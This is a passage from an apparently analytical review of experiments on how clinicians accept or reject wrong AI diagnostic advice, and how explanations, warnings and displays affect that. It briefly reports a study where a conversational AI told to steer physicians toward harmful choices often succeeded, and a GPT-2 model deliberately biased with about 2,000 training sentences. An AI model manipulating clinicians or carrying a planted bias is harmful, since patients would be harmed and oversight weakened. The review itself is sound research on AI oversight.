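That check is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears. The percentages fit only eight of the 20 cases, and GPT-4 was almost certainly right on all eight, because radiologists with the ranked list followed its wrong diagnoses so often that they could hardly have reached 95.8% otherwise. The check therefore covers correct advice on fairly easy cases, where no format had much room to do better than another, and it cannot show how the formats affected the detection of errors. The researchers note that it excludes the cases where the AI made the most difference.

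Another analysis kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the bare answer (p = 0.016). A further analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, and the gain over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6. That adjustment may remove too much, since length is part of what distinguishes an argument from a bare answer.

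So step-by-step reasons probably helped, but perhaps by making correct diagnoses more convincing. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right and its explanation was wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 81.2% of the time with a bare answer. If they had been checking the argument, its mistakes should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis. They seem instead to have compared the diagnosis with the scan and taken the argument as reassurance. That reassurance is useful when the model is usually right, but it is not the same as catching errors, and with a less accurate model it might do harm.

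### Why the ranked list misled radiologists most

GPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses seem to have led radiologists to settle on one too early, which doctors make such lists to avoid. The radiologists followed a wrong first item 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong and 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list.

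Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. They cite 1970s experiments in which people shown fault trees, diagrams of what might be wrong with a machine, failed to notice that whole branches were missing. This could explain why radiologists overlooked diagnoses that were absent from the list, but not why they passed over a correct one in second place. The ranking itself may have led them to prefer the higher option, even though GPT-4 had calculated no probabilities for it.

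The wrong answers in the list format may also have been more plausible. GPT-4 got seven cases wrong in this format and four or five in the others, and the experiment did not control which cases these were. If the extra errors were near misses, such as a tumour that closely resembles the correct one, radiologists would have followed them more often in any format. To isolate the effect of format, an experimenter would have to present the same wrong diagnosis in a list, on its own and with an argument for it. Still, the gap between 80% and 30% is very large, and the case against showing a ranked list from an unreliable model is stronger than the case for showing its reasoning.

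### What could reconcile these results with the trials that found harm

Low baseline accuracy can explain most of the contrast between Xu's physicians and other clinicians. Bernstein's radiologists almost never missed the planted cancers on their own, so the harm from wrong advice was easy to see. Xu's physicians had too few correct answers for their accuracy to fall by a comparable amount. The influence of wrong advice can still be measured when the baseline is low. Teng's medical students were at about the level of guessing, but that trial also counted how often they chose the option that the misleading explanation promoted, and the effect was very large. Counting how often Xu's physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have properly tested the claim that they were resilient.

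A low baseline can't explain the results for the radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasons. The type of error is a more likely explanation. GPT-4's mistakes arose naturally, and such mistakes tend to occur in cases that people also find hard, whereas Qazi's team planted its errors. Deliberate deception may be even more harmful. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that a conversational AI instructed to steer physicians towards harmful choices often succeeded, even in the physicians' own field.

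The task may matter even more than the source of the error. A radiologist has the scan as evidence independent of GPT-4's text, and one with 13 years' experience can probably read it better than GPT-4 could. If the model argues for an abscess but the scan shows a tumour, the radiologist can reject the conclusion without finding the faulty step. Qazi's physicians diagnosed patients from written vignettes, where a language model can quote the same findings the physician relies on. In Cusacovich's simulated consultations, physician and assistant likewise relied on the same conversation. On this account, a separate source of evidence and the skill to read it protect clinicians. This would also explain why Xu's lay people did so badly, since they had a photograph but could not interpret it well enough to contradict the text.

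Access to separate evidence cannot fully explain why the physicians resisted, because radiologists in several other experiments followed wrong advice even though they could see the image. Dratsch's radiologists did so when reading mammograms. They were choosing between neighbouring grades, however, whereas a wrong diagnosis of a CT scan may name a disease that would look visibly different.

Whether physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice is the weakest of the possible explanations. It might account for some of the difference between Xu's two groups, if the 19-point increase holds up in a larger sample. But committing to a diagnosis first is evidently neither necessary for resisting a wrong one nor enough to guarantee it. The radiologists who rejected seven in ten wrong diagnoses had GPT-4's output available when they gave their only answer, and the people misled by Tschandl's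 altered probabilities had all committed to a diagnosis beforehand.

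## Experience, first impressions and contrary evidence as safeguards

The radiologists who rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses had long careers and could check the text against a scan. Hospitals tend to expect senior doctors to catch software errors. Researchers have tested three possible safeguards: experience, an opinion that the clinician forms without the AI, and patient outcomes that contradict the AI.

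### Years of practice

When the suggested grade was wrong in Dratsch's mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct grade more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that years of practice did not predict which radiologists gained from AI (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 2024).

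The study's 140 radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or a fractured rib. For some X-rays they also saw a model's probabilities, without explanations. Five senior chest radiologists made their own estimates, and their average served as the right answer. A radiologist's error was the distance from that average. The effect of AI ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3.

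The team tried to predict this benefit from whether each radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. None of these factors predicted it, alone or in combination. When the team combined all three, the radiologists expected to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09.

Skill, measured as accuracy without AI, did not significantly predict the benefit from AI either when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain far more. That result is misleading because a radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases looks unskilled, and then seems to improve with AI when the luck evens out.

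The size of the AI's error mattered much more than anything about the radiologist.

| Distance of the AI's probability from the right answer | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | −0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | +1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | +3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | +6.6 |
| Over 80 | +16.8 |

All errors of more than 80 points were false alarms, in which the model rated a finding as nearly certain when the senior radiologists thought it was absent. Smaller overestimates also did harm, but underestimates of the same size often helped. Perhaps the radiologists tended to overestimate on those cases themselves, so the model's low estimates brought theirs down.

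Experience may still protect radiologists from wrong advice. The study measured the net benefit of all the advice, good and bad. An experienced radiologist who discounts everything the AI suggests avoids some harm but also loses some help, and the two could cancel out. Bad advice also had little weight in the averages, because only 371 readings were in the worst category, compared with 176,130 in the best. The team did not report whether experienced radiologists performed better in those 371.

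### Skill, training and confidence

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) looked at wrong advice separately. They asked 210 nurses and physicians in Germany whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, skin softened and swollen by long contact with fluid. Each participant judged six photographs alone and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that they could be.

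Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. Participants who had done better on the first six photographs also agreed with wrong advice less often, but age made no difference.

The gap between 46% and 29% exaggerates how much harder it was to mislead the trained group, because untrained people make more mistakes anyway. In a later study by the same team, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 clinicians judged 30 photographs without AI advice. Those with a relevant qualification were wrong 15% of the time and the others 27%. If the same rates applied in the earlier experiment, wrong advice added about 14 percentage points to the trained group's error rate and 19 to the untrained group's. This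 estimate is rough because the later study used deliberately clear photographs and also counted dermatologists as qualified.

On these figures, training protected clinicians mainly by making them right more often to begin with, and perhaps a little by making them harder to sway. After the 2024 analysis adjusted for accuracy on the first six photographs, training was still associated with 12.5 points less agreement with wrong advice. But six photographs are a crude test of skill, so some of that difference probably reflects skill.

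In the 2025 study, clinicians with more than five years of work experience were right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for those with less. Once Kücking and colleagues accounted for qualifications and confidence, neither years of work nor having worked mainly with wounds made a difference. A relevant qualification was associated with an increase in accuracy of about eight percentage points, and each step on a ten-point confidence scale with an increase of 1.5 points.

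This makes sense if years of practice measure exposure rather than learning. A nurse can dress wounds for 20 years without anyone pointing out which ones she misjudged. A certificate at least shows that somebody taught her what to look for. Participants' confidence in their own skill was fairly accurate in this study, but they hadn't seen an AI's opinion, which might distort that confidence.

Other experiments have found that practicing clinicians resist incorrect AI diagnoses better than students do. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. The medical students in Xu's study also seemed to rely on the AI more than physicians did. But students differ from physicians in training as well as in years of experience.

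*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, provides some evidence that experienced doctors do not simply resist all AI advice. Its index of automation bias, on which a value above 1 means that the AI led clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. A second index, which measured how much clinicians clung to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, was also lower among the experienced physicians, at 0.68 compared with 1.1 among students. If these differences are real, the experienced doctors made better use of both good and bad advice.

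### When the AI repeats the clinician's own mistake

Clinicians cannot catch an AI's mistake by comparing its diagnosis with their own first opinion if they have made the same mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this problem, which they call false confirmation, in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Most of the 28 pathology experts in the study had more than 15 years of experience.

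The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If it contains too little, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the percentages again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images. It also showed an explanation, with an example of each kind of cell and coloured dots on the cells it had counted.

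To look for false confirmation, the team selected cases in which an expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points. It then calculated how much weight the expert had given to the first estimate and to the AI's when making the final one.

| | AI close to the expert's first estimate, with a similar error | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
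| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (five-point scale) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts favoured advice that matched their own errors. The weights are weak evidence for this, because when an expert's first estimate is close to the AI's, it is hard to tell which one the final estimate followed. A pathologist who first estimates 40% and then 45% may be following an AI that suggested 45%, or may have judged the image slightly differently the second time. The team also put a case in the first column only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the other two, so it partly selected the cases by their outcome.

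The difference in confidence is easier to believe, and it is not irrational. Two independent estimates that agree are more likely to be right, and a pathologist cannot know when both are making the same mistake. The harm also differs from that of a harmful switch, because these experts had been wrong without the AI too. But they may have lost the doubt that would have led them to count the cells or ask a colleague.

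Such losses could be common. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed an incorrect decision, almost no physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

People do not reliably keep their first diagnosis when an AI contradicts it. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 lay people chose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms and then heard a spoken AI recommendation with a brief reason. Participants changed their diagnosis 46% of the time when the AI disagreed and 1% of the time when it agreed. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely changed when it disagreed. The researchers did not score any answer as correct, so the study measured how often people switched but not whether they should have.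 Clinicians would presumably switch less often than lay people.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

The experts in the pathology experiment worked against a ten-second countdown on half of the images. This time pressure seemed to weaken false confirmation, although the experts relied on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues had expected false confirmation to get worse, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe.

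These two results are probably the same result. For each point by which the first estimate differed from the AI's, the final estimate stayed 0.65 points away from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points away with it. Giving the AI more weight lowers this figure whether or not the person favours advice that agrees with their first estimate. The researchers say that the measure cannot identify confirmation bias on its own. They did not repeat the comparison of weights with and without the countdown, so the effect of time pressure on false confirmation remains unknown.

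There is stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further, scoring reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017).

The AI also reversed some correct judgments about whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (7%) went from right to wrong on this threshold and 29 went from wrong to right, even though the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 reversals were probably noise from judging the same image twice.

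Time pressure did not change the number of these reversals, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The reversed estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), which the team interprets as more severe automation bias. With only 19 estimates in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the new analysis, the experts with the longest careers scored about 0.18 lower for reliance than those with the shortest. The score covers both good and bad advice, so this is consistent with experienced people discounting everything the AI suggests. That would help explain why experience did not predict who gained in the chest X-ray study.

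Experts who were confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, while those who were confident when using it relied on it more. Confidence while using AI is a poor warning sign of error. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study in which general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, wrong AI advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, yet the doctors became 5.7 points more confident. A hospital that asks its doctors to seek a second opinion when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

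### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

Clinicians who cannot tell from a case that the AI is wrong might learn it from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants who said they were physicians.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

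The patients' labels made no difference to recovery rates. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the researchers took 50 as the correct rating. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
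| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the high label and believed it worked better for those patients. Vinas and colleagues conclude that the classification outweighed the evidence. An earlier experiment by the same team had found this pattern in the general public.

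The evidence was weaker than it sounds, partly because the labels affected what the physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 patients with the high label and 11 with the low one. Recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 30 points by chance. A physician who began with some trust in the AI therefore had no strong reason to stop believing that the two groups differed by 20 points, roughly the difference in the ratings.

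The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to excuse. Among patients with the low label, the average physician treated 11 and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. That allowed a reasonable comparison, but the physicians still rated the drug at 47. They may not have been deferring to the AI, though. In both experiments, the rating for the high-label group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many participants may have rated how often patients got better after taking the drug and forgotten those who got better without it, a mistake people also make when no AI is involved.

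The researchers offer a more charitable explanation. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the participants had no knowledge of their own about the invented disease. They may also have assumed that someone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues reply that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries.

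Recruitment is another weakness. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers relied on the site's filter and two questions to check their profession. People seldom misremember their profession, as the researchers argue, but some might falsely claim to be doctors to get into a paid study. If many did, the results would resemble those of the general public, and they do. The pathology team, by contrast, verified the role of each of its 28 experts.

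Feedback seemed to work better in Groh's experiment on skin disease, where physicians saw the correct diagnosis after every photograph. In ordinary practice, physicians mostly learn whether the patient recovered, which is weaker evidence about whether the AI was right because the patient might have recovered anyway. A physician can discover the AI's mistake from recoveries only by comparing groups of patients, including some the AI's label discourages the physician from treating.

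### The limits of skill

Skill at the particular task is the best-supported of these safeguards, especially when it comes from formal training. Forming a first opinion helps mainly clinicians who are skilled enough to get it right, and the physicians in the drug experiments made poor use of contrary evidence. However, no experiment has randomly assigned clinicians' skill levels, and people who seek out a wound-care certificate may have been more careful to begin with.

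The correctness of the AI's recommendation influenced decisions more than even the clinicians' skill did. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses made 1,338 decisions about wounds with the help of AI. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. Good performance without AI multiplied the odds by 2.4, a relevant qualification by 1.4, and longer experience, which did matter in this study, by 1.9. Together these multiply the odds by about 6.5, so on this model a clinician with all three advantages and a wrong recommendation would be less likely to be right than one with none of them and a correct recommendation.

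Skill protects clinicians least when the AI fails on the cases that skilled people also get wrong, as the lung pathology model did. It also helps less when clinicians have no time to use it or must choose between neighbouring grades that experts themselves dispute. Hospitals have the most reason to install AI where skill is scarcest. Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists stand to gain the most from a diagnostic system and are also the most likely to accept its mistakes.

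## Ways of presenting AI advice that were tested against its errors

A hospital cannot quickly make its staff more skilled, but it can change how software presents its advice. In Bernstein's lung cancer experiment, record-keeping and boxes on the image appeared to affect how radiologists responded to the advice. Other researchers have rephrased the advice, hidden the parts most likely to mislead, shown it only after the clinician had made a judgment, or added a warning. Each change weakened the influence of wrong advice in at least one experiment. This can happen because clinicians get better at telling wrong advice from right, or only because they follow less advice overall.

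### An instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of advice matters. The researchers recruited 516 lay people and 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

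Some participants had no AI. The rest saw output from GPT-2, an early language model, presented either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag, which showed only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. The model was either unbiased or trained by the team to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias.

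The table shows how a man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means his identity made no difference, and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher.

| Advice shown | Clinicians, African-American man | Clinicians, Muslim man | Lay people, African-American man | Lay people, Muslim man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
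| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the values for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. Clinicians treated the men alike without AI and when they saw biased flags, but discriminated when they saw biased instructions. Lay people did the same, and clinical experience did not significantly reduce the effect of the instructions.

The flag gave participants nearly the same information as the instruction, because they knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police. But those who saw the flag had to decide for themselves how to act on that risk, and may have stopped to consider whether the man sounded dangerous. When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation and the flag groups saw nothing, so some of the benefit may come from showing less advice.

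The experiment measured unfairness rather than error, because the calls had no official right answers. The decision was also not a diagnosis, although Adam and colleagues compare it to choices clinicians face, such as whether to restrain a patient.

### Hiding the predictions that would mislead

In selective prediction, a model gives no answer when its answer would likely be wrong, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually evaluate this method in simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no answer will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2025 experiment with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure.

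Each clinician judged three patients without AI and six with AI scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. For three of those six, at least one score was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of those scores, but still saw the patient's other scores.

| Outcome where the AI was inaccurate | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
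|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic judgments | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed, among patients who had them | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases diagnosed, among patients without them | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments missed, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

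Hiding the misleading scores brought diagnostic accuracy back almost to its level without AI, but clinicians made different mistakes. They diagnosed fewer diseases that patients did not have, but also fewer that patients did have. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, which was statistically significant. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that increase was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates in medical AI, cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments, which overstates the result for diagnoses.

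Clinicians probably missed treatments because they were reassured when the AI gave no score for a disease. Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and defers on heart failure. A physician may assume that the model found no sign of heart failure, or may think more about pneumonia because it has a score. If the patient has both, they get antibiotics but not the diuretic they also need. The British film readers may have been similarly reassured by mammograms without marks.

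Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by requiring clinicians to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Yet clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when the scores were hidden as when they were shown (42% and 41%). The researchers note that undertreating respiratory failure may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

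Familiarity with decision-support software might help. Compared with no AI, hiding scores raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in their practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

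The experiment probably shows selective prediction at close to its best, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They also hid a few correct scores for realism. A real system would hide low-confidence predictions instead, and would miss errors made with high confidence. For example, a rule that hid only borderline scores would still have shown the high scores from the JAMA trial's age-biased pneumonia model. *OmniMed-Jev* cites two other studies from 2026 as evidence that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically.

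### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Asking clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's should therefore weaken the AI's influence. The dermatology experiment that varied this order had too few physicians in each group to show whether the order matters.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the output together with each image. The other eight first recorded a provisional answer, then saw the output and could revise their answer. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a likelihood for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above, without further explanation.

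| Measure | AI shown at once | Radiologist commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked present when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |

Committing first slightly reduced agreement with the AI (p = 0.04) and made no clear difference to accuracy or time. Most findings are absent from most dogs, so agreement would be high in both groups regardless, and the figures for flagged findings show the effect better. Radiologists' speed ranged from about one minute per image to over six, so a study of 19 radiologists could easily have missed a difference in time.

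Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They rated its output useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for radiologists who saw it from the start, though this difference could be due to chance. They also seemed less inclined to ask a colleague. When they saw a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

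The timing of the AI's output made almost no difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of these flagged findings as present when they saw the output from the start, and 65% when they committed to their own judgment first. They may have examined these findings carefully either way.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest of these changes to make. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments, none with a sample of clinicians. The participants, whom the researchers describe as non-experts, were 175 university students in the first experiment, and 198 and 243 people from the recruitment website Prolific in the other two.

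Participants imagined that they were clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging only whether pictures showed more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 split in favour of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest saw no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

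| Experiment and message | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong, with the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First, "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| First, "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| Second, general warning | 17% | 30% |
| Third, general warning | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy. The evidence is weak because the difference between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. In the third and largest experiment, the warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. Another group in that experiment worked without AI and misclassified only 4% of the same kind of sample, while people using the AI made eight times as many mistakes even with a warning.

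Participants who received no warning accepted many of the AI's mistakes, but not because they thought it was nearly perfect. In the first experiment, they estimated afterwards that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%.

Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers had switched the AI off. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning kept people from acquiring the AI's bias, because only the group without a warning did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the groups with and without a warning did not differ significantly from each other. The same reasoning misled readers of the antidepressant experiment. The second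 experiment supports the inference better, since people who had read the warning made significantly fewer of these errors across the whole task.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias reduced trust in a fair model.

### Following less or choosing better

A change that protects people from wrong advice can still make their decisions worse overall. Suppose a physician and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 70 and the physician in 30. With the usual display, the physician accepts the AI's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. Two new displays would each lower that rate to 60%.

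| Display | Right suggestions accepted (of 70) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| New display A: the physician accepts less of everything | 42 | 18 | 54 |
| New display B: the physician rejects mainly wrong suggestions | 54 | 6 | 78 |

Display A lowers the number of correct decisions from 62 to 54, because the physician rejects more good suggestions as well as more wrong ones. Display B raises it to 78. Both new displays would look successful in an experiment that measured only responses to wrong advice.

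*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, since when they agree it is impossible to tell whether the AI influenced the person. The person's discrimination loss is how far they fall short of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but on the cases where it has the greatest advantage. If the cases contained enough information to identify every wrong suggestion, the ideal decision-maker would accept 60 right suggestions and no wrong ones, and make 90 correct decisions. The loss would be 36 cases with display A and 12 with display B.

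Three of the studies reported enough data for a rough comparison. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary display and the second is for the changed one.

| Change | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding misleading scores (Jabbour and colleagues, diagnoses) | 86%, 86% | 53%, 62% |
| Committing first (Fogliato and colleagues, findings on which experts usually agree) | 96%, 94% | 62%, 66% |
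| "20% wrong" (Vicente and Matute, first experiment) | 95%, 93% | 71%, 87% |
| General warning (second experiment) | 94%, 94% | about 70%, 83% |
| General warning (third experiment) | 97%, 95% | 65%, 68% |

(For the warnings, the column for right advice covers only samples with the opposite 60-to-40 split, which should be about equally hard.)

Having radiologists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice seems to have an effect like display A's. Their accuracy fell by two points when the AI was right and rose by four when it was wrong, although both differences could be due to chance. On those figures, committing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and the AI tested was wrong on about 6%.

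Warnings look more like display B in the first two experiments, because they helped people when the advice was wrong and hardly hurt them when it was right. But the task made this easy, since anyone who looked properly at the cells could see the answer, and a warning only had to make people look. A physician who looks again at a difficult scan may still not know whether the AI is right, and can then respond to the warning only by following the AI less often.

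Adam's experiment is harder to classify because it compared a biased model with an unbiased one rather than wrong answers with right ones. When clinicians saw an instruction to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.7 times as high if it came from the unbiased model and 2.8 times as high if it came from the biased one, so they did not distinguish between the two. With flags, the figures were 1.6 for the unbiased model and 0.9 for the biased one. The flag seems to have weakened the influence of both models, but clinicians still gave some weight to the unbiased one. Based on the published intervals, the difference between 1.6 and 0.9 is borderline statistically significant. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians noticed that the biased model recommended calling the police unreasonably often. Lay people largely disregarded flags from either model.

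Hiding misleading scores gave clinicians the full benefit of the accurate ones, but in that experiment the researchers had already identified which scores were misleading. The other three changes are the same in every case, so they cannot indicate which suggestion is wrong and can only prompt clinicians to use what they already know. Similarly, Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that an explanation would not change the decision of an ideal decision-maker who already had the case and the AI's advice. Real clinicians know much less about how a model behaves, so they can still learn something new from an explanation.

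A warning can also vary with the case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Their earlier trial had found harm even among physicians with 20 hours of AI training. In the new trial, they randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The case ratings were based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

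Physicians shown the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point gap between flawed and error-free advice in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. This is the best evidence so far that changing how a language model's advice is presented can help physicians when the advice is sometimes wrong. But the gain is an average over all six vignettes, so it is unclear how much came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting correct advice more readily. The general accuracy figure and the traffic light were also always shown together, so either could have produced the effect.

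Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other language models to detect, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's output. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may make it too, and the light could be green. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could add to the pressure to accept it, as high probabilities did in Tschandl's skin cancer experiment.

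## What the trials say about experts who judge AI reasoning

Qazi's traffic light used three other language models to judge ChatGPT's recommendations. AI developers also pay physicians and other experts to read a model's answers, along with the reasoning behind them, and score each one. Developers use some of these ratings in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind the raters preferred. Developers also use ratings to check how good a model is.

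A small number of expert ratings can affect how thousands of AI reports are graded. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models give second opinions on 300 difficult cases. They used physicians' ratings on 110 of the cases to calibrate another language model as a judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on the other 190. If the physicians tended to miss a certain kind of error, the judge may have learned to miss it too.

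The trials with clinicians suggest that expert raters will also miss some errors. That inference depends on three premises:

1. Rating an answer is like using it to diagnose a patient.
2. The explanations that raters read are like those in the trials.
3. The errors that raters face are like those in the trials.

Each premise is only partly true. Some of the differences favour raters and others favour clinicians.

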